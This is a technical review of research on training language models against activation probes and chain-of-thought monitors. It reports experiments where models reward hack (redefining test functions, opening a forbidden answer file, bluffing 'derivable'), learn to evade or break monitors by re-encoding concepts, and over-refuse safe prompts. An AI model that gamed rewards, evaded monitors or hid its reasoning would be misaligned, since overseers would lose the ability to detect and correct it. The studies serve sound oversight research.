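| Difference of means, frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.03 | 81% |

The frozen-copy reward removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. The trained Mistral failed to answer a third of them, up from 9%. Fel and colleagues had required each chosen checkpoint to answer at least 80% of a different set of safe prompts, but Mistral fell below that rate on the new prompts.

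Longer training made this worse. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, harmfulness was still 0.01, but Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts and Llama only 58%. Their replies to harmful requests had become long moralising passages or strings of refusals. The frozen reader scored this text well, much as frozen reward models had scored other useless text well in earlier experiments.

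### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Libon and colleagues found that frozen probes fail, while Fel and colleagues got their lowest harmfulness scores with a frozen reader, but the two studies froze different things. Libon and colleagues froze only the probe's weights. Its input still came from the changing policy, and gradients flowed through its score. Fel and colleagues also froze the network that supplied the reader's input, and no gradient reached the policy through that network.

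The results agree where the designs match. When Fel and colleagues trained with gradients against a fixed probe, harmfulness stalled between 0.53 and 0.62. With a refitted probe, it fell to between 0.05 and 0.07 after 50 updates, but by then the models answered only 36% to 52% of safe prompts. Libon and colleagues reported at most 6% over-refusal for checkpoints from the end of training or earlier, which they chose by harmfulness and general ability. Fel and colleagues also set a requirement for answering safe prompts when choosing their checkpoints, which excluded some of the least harmful ones.

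The table above also suggests that blocking the gradient matters more than freezing the network. The detached reader on the current policy reduced harmfulness about as much as the frozen copy did, even though its input kept changing and its direction was recomputed after every update.

But part of the improvement comes from the choice of direction. On the same frozen copy of Llama, the difference of means reduced harmfulness to 0.01, while the other readers, including Libon and colleagues' linear probe and their set of 16, ended between 0.05 and 0.27. A probe learns whatever direction best separates the labelled examples, which may not be the direction along which activations change as text becomes more harmful. The refitted probes and the new rewards therefore differ in both the reader and the gradient path. Each setting was also run only once.

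A fixed direction can still help when the network is changing, even with gradients. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier on photos in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Without a penalty, accuracy on the hardest combinations of bird and background was about 52%. Penalising the classifier for relying on a fixed direction that represented the background raised accuracy to about 85%, but the network began to represent the background along a different direction that the penalty did not cover. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps raised accuracy to about 95%.

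With a language model, by contrast, both fixed and recomputed directions worked. Preference training made OLMo 3 7B more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Penalizing the model for relying on the direction for this behaviour kept the behaviour near its original level and preserved the other benefits of the training.

Fel and colleagues' analysis of a two-layer linear network may explain the difference. If a penalty blocks one representation of a concept, a new one grows at a rate proportional to how much the concept would reduce the remaining task error. In the bird photos, the background predicts the label perfectly, so the pressure to represent it elsewhere is strong. In the preference data, a judge found that fewer than 1% of the examples looked sycophantic, so the pressure may have been weaker.

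### A forbidden file and an honest alternative

In the harmfulness experiments, the probe's score was the only reward. Fel and colleagues also tested probes as a penalty added to an ordinary task reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They gave the model a range that contained the target and told it not to open a file containing the exact value. A correct answer on the first attempt earned 1 point, and later attempts earned slightly less. The model could earn full marks by opening the file or by noticing that the target was always the lowest number in the range. The researchers counted the second method as honest.

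Without a penalty, the share of games in which the model cheated by opening the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Removing those games from the training data prevented this in only one of three runs.

The probe penalty worked much better. For each attempt, the program took the highest probe score at any token, compared it with the scores of 31 other attempts at the same problem, and subtracted a multiple of the difference from the reward. Fel and colleagues tried this with a detached score on the current policy, with gradients through the score, and with a frozen reader. All three versions nearly eliminated cheating within about ten updates, and honest solutions reached 96% to 98% by the end of training.

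The version with gradients also worked, even though a fixed probe with gradients failed on harmfulness, probably for two reasons. First, the penalty on the reward kept the log π term, which Libon and colleagues' loss lacks. This part of the penalty compares each attempt with others in its group, so shifting every score by the same amount doesn't reduce it. Second, the policy could earn full marks in the game honestly, so it had little to gain from continuing to cheat.

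The policies were then tested on 512 chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, without any training on chess:

| Training on Countdown | Opened the forbidden file | Solved the puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Task reward only | 99% | 1% |
| Probe penalty, current policy's activations | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Probe penalty, frozen reader | At most 0.4% | 71% |

The frozen reader's advantage in the last row does not show that freezing helps. The frozen reader in these experiments was Qwen3.6-35B, a larger and newer model than the 9-billion-parameter policy, so it may have detected cheating more accurately for that reason. Separating the two explanations would require a frozen reader the same size as the policy, or a larger reader that changes during training. In the harmfulness experiments, where the frozen reader was a copy of the policy's starting model, it had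 no clear advantage over the detached reader.

### Whether to train on a model's internals at all

Some AI safety researchers think developers should never use interpretability tools, including probes, as a training signal. Mowshowitz (2025) calls the practice *The Most Forbidden Technique*. The concern is that developers need these tools to check whether a model is behaving well, and training against them may teach the model to evade the check without improving its behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2022, concluding that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *In (Highly Contingent!) Defense of Interpretability-in-the-Loop ML Training* quotes this conclusion but defends the practice under certain conditions.

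Libon and colleagues' fixed probes clearly illustrate the problem, because an engineer who relied on them would have concluded that the model was safe.

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, replies that this is a reason to study the methods rather than avoid them. All training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept measures based on behaviour but reject those based on internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reasons and not only because it knows someone is watching.

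Nanda adds that gradient descent usually takes the easiest route. The probe has to be very robust if a model can do well only by breaking it, but if there is also an acceptable way to do well, breaking the probe only has to be harder than learning that alternative. The Countdown result fits this argument, although Fel and colleagues did not run a version without an acceptable alternative.

His main worry is that if developers refit a probe regularly, for example every 100 steps, the model may end up with activations that no probe can easily read. If the probe is frozen instead, he expects that a newly trained one would probably still work afterwards. He also expected refitting to make the training more effective, and Libon and colleagues later found that it did. Even with refitting, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty after their training runs, which they take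 as evidence against a complete ban. But the runs lasted at most 50 updates, on models with up to 14 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about longer training or larger models.

The argument continued in the comments on Nanda's post, partly because of Goodfire's plans. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* describes a long-term aim of using interpretability to see what a model would learn from its data and then change what it does learn. One critic replied that the essential safeguard is a detector that plays no part in training, because developers who train against a model's internals need an independent way to check whether bad behaviour is gone or only seems to be. The critic also expected companies to adopt a useful method unless someone had already shown that it causes evasion, when companies should have to show that it doesn't.

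In his post, Nanda acknowledges that interpretability could serve as such a check, but argues that it is not yet reliable enough for developers to depend on. He writes that he does not trust any existing lie detector. He also leaves open how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient passes through it, and whether training against one probe would disable other kinds of interpretability tools.

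## Monitors that read the model's text during training

A text monitor reads what a model writes, unlike a probe, which reads the model's activations. Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading this text can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching a model's actions and outputs alone.

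A fixed monitor enters reinforcement learning like this:

1. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer, or takes a series of actions, and the task's own reward scores the result.
2. The monitor, usually a language model with a fixed prompt, reads some or all of the text and scores how strongly it suggests misbehaviour. A score above a threshold counts as a flag.
3. The program subtracts a penalty for the flag or leaves the flagged response out of the update. In some designs it instead pays a reward that depends on the monitor's verdict.
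4. The policy's weights change, and the monitor's stay the same.

Unlike a judge that gives better answers higher scores, a monitor used as a penalty treats every unflagged response alike. It scores an empty response the same as an excellent one, so the task reward has to supply all of the incentive to do the work.

### How penalties and filters compare

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports on 670 training runs with Qwen3-4B. Most of the tests used LeetCode programming problems with a loophole: the model could redefine the function that runs the tests, so that any answer passed. Passing earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. The model trained without a chain of thought, so the monitors read its answers. The main text monitor was a judge, Qwen3 235B, whose prompt described reward hacking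 (earning reward through a flaw in the set-up) in general terms without mentioning this loophole. Other runs used activation probes.

With no monitor, all ten runs on the standard problems learned the hack. The researchers compared three interventions:

| Intervention | Effect on a response | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded penalty | A flag costs a fixed number of points | Most runs still hacked when a flag cost 3 points |
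| Progressive penalty | The cost rises with the monitor's score | Less hacking, but some runs stopped solving problems |
| Screening | The program drops flagged responses from the update | No benefit with the judge |

Light penalties failed because hacking still increased the reward. Screening has a different weakness, which is that it drops responses without penalizing the policy for them. Even with perfect labels, the policy learned to hack in four of ten screened runs. The labels counted a response as a hack only if it replaced the tests and lacked a correct solution. Responses that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so the policy replaced tests more often.

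### Random and systematic errors

Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. With a 90% accurate monitor and a 3-point penalty, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, so the honest attempt scores higher on average. At 70% accuracy, the hack earns 1.4 and the honest attempt 0.65.

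Even so, the 70% monitor did at least as well as the real judge, which had been 86% accurate on labelled answers before training. A judge tends to miss the same kinds of hack, which a policy can learn to produce, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn. Under the judge's penalty, for example, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. The judge was slightly worse at catching these hacks, but the correlation was only −0.03, so no single feature accounts for much of its failure.

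Accuracy before training also poorly predicted which judge would remain reliable during training. GLM 5.1 started at 85%, about the same as Qwen3 235B, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason first helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

Even without a monitor, using easier problems reduced hacking from 100% of runs to 60%, probably because honest attempts earned the reward more often. In two other tasks, the team combined easier problems with a lower flagging threshold and a more capable judge. In medical chat, agreement with patients' wrong guesses fell by 23.2 percentage points without reducing performance. In biography writing, the rate of responses padded with false facts fell by 86.2 points. The biographies were still less accurate than those from a model trained without the loophole,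 with 32% of claims supported compared with 49%.

### Useless answers that draw no penalty

Twelve of the 670 runs degenerated, meaning that the policy nearly stopped producing correct answers but did not learn the hack. In ten of them, the policy had found responses that the monitor did not penalise. Some were valid programs that did not attempt the problem, such as one that returned its input unchanged or one that printed "Hello, world!". Others were blank, filled with whitespace or garbled.

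Such answers spread because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with others to the same prompt. Suppose the monitor flags 15 of 16 responses, all of which compile but are wrong, so each earns 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. The 16th, a one-line program that is also wrong, draws almost no penalty and earns 0.45. That is about 2.8 points above the group's average, so the update makes such programs more likely. In the example that Wong and colleagues plot, nearly all the flags were false alarms, so the policy was avoiding penalties for misconduct it had not committed.

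The other two degenerate runs used a reward with partial credit, and their responses grew until they hit the length limit. Neither run involved evasion.

Under 2% of runs degenerated (12 of 670), but the risk depended heavily on the penalty. With a progressive penalty weighted at twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs degenerated. At that weight, the average penalty was close to the reward for a correct answer, and avoiding the monitor became the main thing the policy could learn.

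### Rewarding informative reasoning

Two papers from 2026 train models to be easier to monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use no monitor in the reward. The model writes n pairs of reasoning z and output o for each prompt x, and pair i earns

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))],

where |o_i| is the output's length in tokens. The program holds the weights of π fixed while it computes the rewards for an update. The reward is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning tells a reader about the output beyond what the prompt does. Suppose there are eight pairs, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other seven. The average is 0.1875, and the bracket equals log(0.8/0.1875), or 1.45 nats. If all eight pieces of reasoning make the output equally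 likely, the reward is zero.

With this reward alone, the model could develop a private code between its reasoning and its answers, as the translation agents did. The researchers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model and use a chi-squared penalty to limit changes in which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. The model remains free to change the reasoning itself. They also cap the reward within each group, so that training concentrates on the less informative reasoning.

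One test began with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to pass the visible tests on short Python problems while hiding this from a monitor. After the new training, a frozen monitor read only the reasoning, and hidden tests identified the hacks:

| Training | Reasoning length (tokens) | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
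| Information reward with penalty | 237 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Information reward alone | 359 | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for length | 233 | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Multiplying the hacking rate by the share of hacks the monitor missed shows that undetected hacks fell from about 85% of programs to 17%. Most of this drop came from the model hacking less, since the monitor still missed over 60% of the remaining hacks. The starting model could already write correct code when given better reasoning. With the trained model's reasoning, it solved 47.6% of the problems, nearly as many as the trained model did.

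The last row is a control that rewarded the model for every token of reasoning. At a similar reasoning length, detection barely improved, and the model padded its reasoning by copying out the program. In a customer-support task, the model repeated itself instead, and 179 of 800 responses never finished. The length reward was competitive only at restoring reasoning that earlier training had shortened.

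The information reward also led to some copying. On the Python problems, 34.7% of the reasoning texts contained parts of the answer. Removing the copied parts lowered detection only from 37.4% to 35.6%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the reasoning became shorter but gave a monitor better evidence of whether the answer would be safe. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

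### Rewarding a model for stating its reasons

The other paper, *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), does put a frozen judge in the loop. The researchers add to a prompt something that may sway the model, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive. The judge reads the answer and the reasoning in separate calls. The first checks whether the answer shows the behaviour that the addition encourages, and the second checks whether the reasoning commits to that behaviour and cites the addition as a reason.

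| | Reasoning cites the addition | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shows the behaviour | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not | −2 | 0 |

A model therefore scores 6 points lower for hiding an influence than for stating it. But a model that gives in to pressure and says so gets 4 points, while one that ignores the pressure gets none. Because a model scores higher for admitting bad behaviour than for behaving well, a developer would need a separate reward to discourage the bad behaviour.

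The training judge was a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three other models served as monitors in the evaluation, so a gain could not come only from habits that scored well with the training judge. The researchers also accounted for cases in which the model would have behaved the same way without the addition. Suppose the behaviour occurs 80% of the time with the addition and 20% without it, and the monitor flags 60% of the cases where the behaviour occurs with the addition. At least three-quarters of those cases are then due to the addition, and the monitor catches between 47% and 80% of the cases the addition caused. The paper calculates two scores by multiplying the lower and upper bounds by the monitor's accuracy on responses without the behaviour.

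Fu and colleagues tested this reward and two methods of training on a teacher's guidance, each on three models. The upper score rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, and the lower score rose in 26. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 30.5 points, with the largest coming from the reward-based method on Mistral Small 3.2.

One example involves an app that collects user data but is marketed as privacy-friendly. Before training, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would refuse to deceive customers, but its answer promoted the app's privacy anyway. After training, its answers still promoted privacy, but it wrote in its reasoning that the aim was more downloads, and all three monitors caught this every time. The experiments did not cover models instructed to conceal their reasons or avoid a monitor.

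### Keeping one monitor out of training

Penalising flagged reasoning can teach a model to stop showing it. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) conclude that a low score from the training monitor does not establish that the behaviour is under control, and that developers need a check outside the training loop. Developers can keep at least one monitor out of training, so that its flags never affect the reward or determine which responses the policy learns from.

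If developers hold back their best monitor, they must train with a weaker one, and Wong and colleagues found that stronger judges led to less hacking. Developers also have to leave some known misbehaviour in place, because training on the held-out monitor's flags would end its independence. Repeatedly choosing the run it flags least would also gradually end that independence.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a rule for weighing this cost. It considers models that scheme, meaning that they hide misaligned aims. Suppose training would produce an aligned model with probability 30%, a schemer the monitor can detect with probability 60%, and one it cannot detect with probability 10%. If training against the monitor only removes detectable schemers, the chance of an aligned model rises to 75%, but the chance of an undetectable schemer also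 rises, to 25%. To keep that second chance at 10% or less, training must multiply the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers by at least

1 + P(detectable schemer)/P(aligned) = 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3.

Nobody can yet measure this multiplier well. The post suggests training against some monitors and evaluating with others, but a commenter doubted that developers could find enough monitors with unrelated errors. The commenter advised keeping monitors as far from training as possible, as did the critic who answered Nanda's post on probes. The post's author replied that this is not always practical. When a failure is frequent and each instance is mild, as with deliberate underperformance, developers gain little by continuing to observe it.

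The separation can also break down by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes a case where OpenAI unintentionally graded models' reasoning during training. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability, and its evidence removed about 80% of the reviewer's added concern.

A held-out monitor helps only if its errors differ from the training monitor's. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of hacks at first, and the policy then learns to produce only hacks that the training monitor misses. The held-out monitor still catches 90% of those hacks if the two monitors' errors are unrelated, but none if both miss exactly the same hacks.

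The evidence from Wong and colleagues is closer to the second case. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. On the same responses, the accuracy of three judges from other developers, which were not used in training, fell by 30% to 34%. All four judges used the same prompt and read the same text, so changing only the model provided little independence. The estimates are rough because there were so few runs, and the researchers suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better.

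Two monitors that read only the model's reasoning also both depend on what the model writes there, which can become less revealing. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. A more independent check uses different evidence, such as hidden tests that run the program or a record of which files the model opened. Where no such evidence exists, people can label a sample of the policy's latest responses, including unflagged ones, and measure how often both monitors miss the same problem.

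## Testing whether a fixed probe still reads the trained model

When a probe stops flagging a policy after training, the unwanted behaviour may be gone, or the policy's activations may have drifted away from where the probe was accurate. Developers can tell these cases apart with texts whose labels they already know:

1. Before training, they set aside labelled texts that the probe did not learn from.
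2. After training, they run these texts through the trained model and record its activations at the probe's layer.
3. They score the activations with the original probe, leaving its weights and cutoff unchanged.
4. They train a new probe on the trained model's activations for other labelled texts, and score the same held-out texts with it.

The trained model only has to read these texts, not write them, so the test works even if the model no longer produces the unwanted behaviour.

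| Original probe | Refitted probe | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The original reading survived |
| Fails | Works | The model still represents the concept, but the representation moved |
| Fails | Fails | The information may be gone, or only a more flexible reader can find it |

If only the original probe works, the refitting probably went wrong, for example because there were too few labels.

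### Ranking and cutoff

Most studies measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. This is the same measure as the AUC that Wang reported for judges. Suppose a probe gives three harmful texts scores of 3, 2 and −1, and three safe texts scores of 1, −2 and −3. The harmful text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

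AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0, this probe flags two of the three harmful texts and passes two of the three safe ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two shares, is 67%. If training lowers every score by 4, the AUROC is still 0.89, but the probe flags nothing and its balanced accuracy falls to 50%.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked a 3-billion-parameter model whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Reinforcement learning gave a fixed reward for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, but rewarded "underivable" only if a program accepted the model's list of everything that does follow. When honest attempts received less reward on average than the fixed amount, the model usually learned to bluff by answering "derivable" whatever the truth. Before this training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe to separate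 derivable from underivable statements. They used it only for measurement, so the model had no incentive to evade it.

Each row below is the end of one training run:

| Underivable cases the model answered correctly | Refitted probe's accuracy | Original probe's accuracy | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 0.916 |
| 35% | 98.3% | 87.1% | 0.999 |
| 85% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.999 |
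| 99% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 1.000 |

In the ten runs on this task where honest answers almost disappeared, the original probe's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, but with its original cutoff of 0, it misclassified 55% to 98% of underivable cases as derivable. Underivable cases averaged scores of 2 to 13 in these runs, up from −18 to −9 in the honest runs, while derivable cases averaged 22 to 27. A higher cutoff would recover much of the lost accuracy, but choosing one requires new labelled examples.

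### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues extend the two-probe test to five levels, each of which lets the developer change more of the original monitor:

| Level | Reader |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged |
| 2 | A refitted linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A refitted nonlinear probe at the same layer |
| 4 | A probe at a different layer of the same model |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output |

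Success at level 5 doesn't show that anyone can read the concept inside the trained model. A frozen copy that reads the policy's text is a level 5 monitor, even if it uses a linear probe.

In their experiments, the original reading failed in three ways.

**Re-encoding** moves the concept to a new direction, where a refitted linear probe can find it. This happened in the bird-photo experiment when the penalty applied only to a fixed background direction.

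**Erasure** removes the concept from the layer. One penalty in the same experiment was the product of the classifier output's sensitivity to the background direction and the amount of that direction in the activations. The network could reduce this product to zero by no longer representing the background. The average activations for land and water then merged, and even a refitted nonlinear probe couldn't recover the background. At the last layer, this is good evidence that the classifier can't use the background either, because the probe is more powerful than the part of the network after that layer.

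**Nonlinear encoding** keeps the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read. Fel and colleagues found this when they used LEACE, which removes a concept by making the average activations of two groups equal. At the layer where they applied it, the original linear probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted one 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers.

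Equal averages can hide a concept u. Suppose c and u are each +1 or −1, and a layer contains the two activations c and cu. The activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when u is +1, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when u is −1. Each pair averages to (0, 0), and no straight line separates the two pairs, but multiplying the two activations gives u, and a later layer can approximate this multiplication.

Fel and colleagues do not claim these are the only three ways. For example, a model might also spread a concept over several layers or token positions.

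### A two-layer model of re-encoding

A small linear network shows why a concept comes back after one direction is blocked during training. The input x contains a useful feature c and an unwanted feature u. The first layer computes activations z = Wx, a fixed projection P deletes the direction that carried u at the start, and the output is ŷ = wᵀPz. This deletion is the limit of an increasingly strong penalty.

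Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and W_u the column of W that multiplies u. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

dW_u/dt = −(Pw) E[δu].

The vector Pw is the part of the output weights that remains after the deletion. Nothing changes along the deleted direction. The vector u immediately starts to grow along the direction the output already uses to read c, because the formula doesn't require any of the new encoding to exist first.

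Suppose the correct output is c + u, where c and u are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. One activation equals u, another equals c, and the output is their sum. Deleting the first activation leaves an output of c. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient with respect to the output is δ = −u, so E[δu] = −1. One update with a step size of 0.1 then changes the second activation from c to c + 0.1u. The original probe still receives zero for every input, but a refitted probe can detect a small amount of u, which grows with further training. Because c and u now share a direction, deleting that direction would also remove some of c.

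Repeating the deletion can lead the model to encode u nonlinearly. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small network with nonlinear layers before and after the deletion, recalculating the deleted direction at regular intervals for 6,000 steps. With intervals of 20 steps or more, a linear probe explained 90% to 93% of the variation in u. With intervals of 10 steps or fewer, it explained at most 1.4%, while a small nonlinear network explained 99%. The model's accuracy stayed at about 80% right after a fresh deletion, compared with the 65% possible without u, so the model was still using u.

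This resembles Nanda's worry that regular refitting could leave activations that no simple probe can read. The intervals don't carry over to language models, because the effect of an interval depends on how fast the network re-encodes the concept between refits. The result also comes from one run, in which the program deleted the direction instead of penalising it.

### What happened to probes used in training

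Fel and colleagues compared the original probe with a refitted one on their language models. For Countdown, the game with a forbidden file, they took transcripts from the starting model and ran them through each checkpoint. For harmfulness, they used 1,000 held-out answers from the labelled dataset.

| Training | Measure | Original probe before | Original probe after | Refitted probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
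| Countdown, gradients through the probe | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Countdown, no such gradients | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness, gradients through the probe, 50 updates | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmfulness, gradients through the probe, 400 updates (Mistral) | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |

When the harmfulness score was used only as a reward, with no gradient passing through the probe, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.87 without any harmfulness penalty.

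An AUROC of 0.30 means the original probe ranked a safe answer above a harmful one about 70% of the time. In that run, a nonlinear probe scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a refitted linear one. The gain was similar without a harmfulness penalty, so the concept had mostly moved to a new linear direction rather than into a nonlinear encoding.

One comparison isolates the effect of passing a gradient through the probe. The researchers first trained models with a harmfulness loss that a frozen copy computed from the text. They then added a penalty whose gradient passed through the original probe on the policy's own activations. Adding this penalty lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama. They ran each harmfulness setting only once, but the difference was in the same direction for both models and in Countdown.

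Using an original probe from another layer gave little protection. The penalty acted at layer 19, but original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards because the gradient also changed the earlier layers. Longer training made the activations larger, and some passed a limit beyond which the program left them out of the loss. The training loss could then be low because activations had passed this limit and were no longer penalized.

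Shifting every score across a fixed cutoff, as in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, would not change the AUROC. The drop that Fel and colleagues measured therefore means that training also made the original probe's ranking worse.

Libon and colleagues mainly tested refitted probes. For models trained against continuously updated probes, a probe fitted from scratch reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness at each model's best layer, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, it reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. On a dataset unrelated to training or evaluation, the AUROC changed by at most 0.02.

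The result was weaker on MASK, the test on which the model's honesty had improved. A probe fitted on the training data had an AUROC of 0.73 on MASK before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Training lowered the score only slightly, but the probe was already a poor monitor for these questions.

### Why a direction can rotate without breaking the probe

When Fel and colleagues rewarded Mistral using a frozen copy, the difference between its average activations for harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. Training through the probe rotated this difference by up to 62 degrees and harmed the probe's performance much more, so the angle alone does not explain whether a probe fails.

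If v is this difference of means, the best linear probe points along Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The probe therefore gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons.

Suppose the average harmful activation minus the average safe one is (1.6, 0). Within each group, the activations are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first axis and 5 on the second. A probe that reads only the first axis has an AUROC of 0.87. Training then changes the difference to (1.6, 1.9), a rotation of 50 degrees. The gap and spread on the first axis don't change, so the original probe's AUROC is still 0.87. The best new probe would be less than 3 degrees from the original and reach 0.88, because the second axis is too noisy to add much.

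If the difference had rotated 50 degrees without becoming longer, the gap on the first axis would have shrunk to 1.03 and the AUROC would have fallen to 0.77. Developers therefore need to test the original probe, not just measure the angle.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, used probes that distinguish reasoning problems from factual questions to compare a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Refitted probes had an AUROC of 1.00, although their directions differed from those of the old probes by about 63 degrees on average. Nobody had trained this model against a probe, so ordinary training can also rotate a concept's direction. The comparison shows that the information survived, but it doesn't establish whether the original probe would still work.

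A direction can rotate only slightly during training. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tracked a direction related to answering from supplied text while a model trained on preference pairs. The model's score on this skill rose from 0.577 to 0.961, but the direction stayed within about 15 degrees of where it began.

### A probe that reads a frozen copy

If a probe reads a frozen copy of a model, we learn something different from testing it. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) trained a probe to recognise padding, the reasoning a model writes after it could already give the correct answer. To label padding, they interrupted the reasoning after each step, asked for a final answer, and counted every step after the first correct answer as padding. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the starting model processed the policy's responses, and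 those with a high average probe score received no reward.

On programming problems, the researchers made new labels in the same way for responses from before, during and after training. The original probe had an AUROC of 1.000 each time. This is higher than the 0.928 it scored on held-out examples before reinforcement learning, so the newly labeled examples may have been easier to separate.

The probe reads only the frozen copy's activations, so this audit tests whether the probe remains accurate on the policy's new writing. It can't show whether the policy's own activations remain readable.

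Parekh and Goyal also trained a new probe on the updated policy. It flagged 29.0% of responses from ordinary training and 6.9% from training with the filter, close to the original probe's 26.7% and 7.6%. The similar totals support the reported reduction in padding, as does an independent judge that did not see the probe's scores. However, the two probes may have flagged different responses, and each condition had only one training run.

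### Labels, shortcuts and behaviour

A refitted probe, like a retrained reward model, needs labels from an independent source. The labels on old texts are still valid, but those texts may not include the kinds of misbehaviour the policy learned during training, so developers also need labelled samples of its latest outputs.

A probe trained on correct labels can still learn a shortcut. Nabi matched the lengths of the reasoning problems and factual questions, but a classifier that used only word frequencies still reached an AUROC of 0.99, so the probe's perfect score is weak evidence that it detected reasoning. Bottman and Oblomkov built each underivable case by changing one element of one rule in a derivable case, which made shortcuts harder to learn. Refitting the probe with randomly assigned labels is another useful check, especially if the probe is flexible enough to memorise its examples.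 Nabi's linear probe scored 0.48 on this check, close to chance.

An accurate probe may detect a concept without detecting bad behaviour. In one of Libon and colleagues' trained models, a refitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless recipe. The bluffing models' activations still distinguished true from false answers, but the models gave the false answers anyway. In Countdown, training with gradients through the probe nearly eliminated cheating but left the original probe performing close to chance. Developers therefore have to measure the policy's behaviour separately, whether or not the original probe still works.
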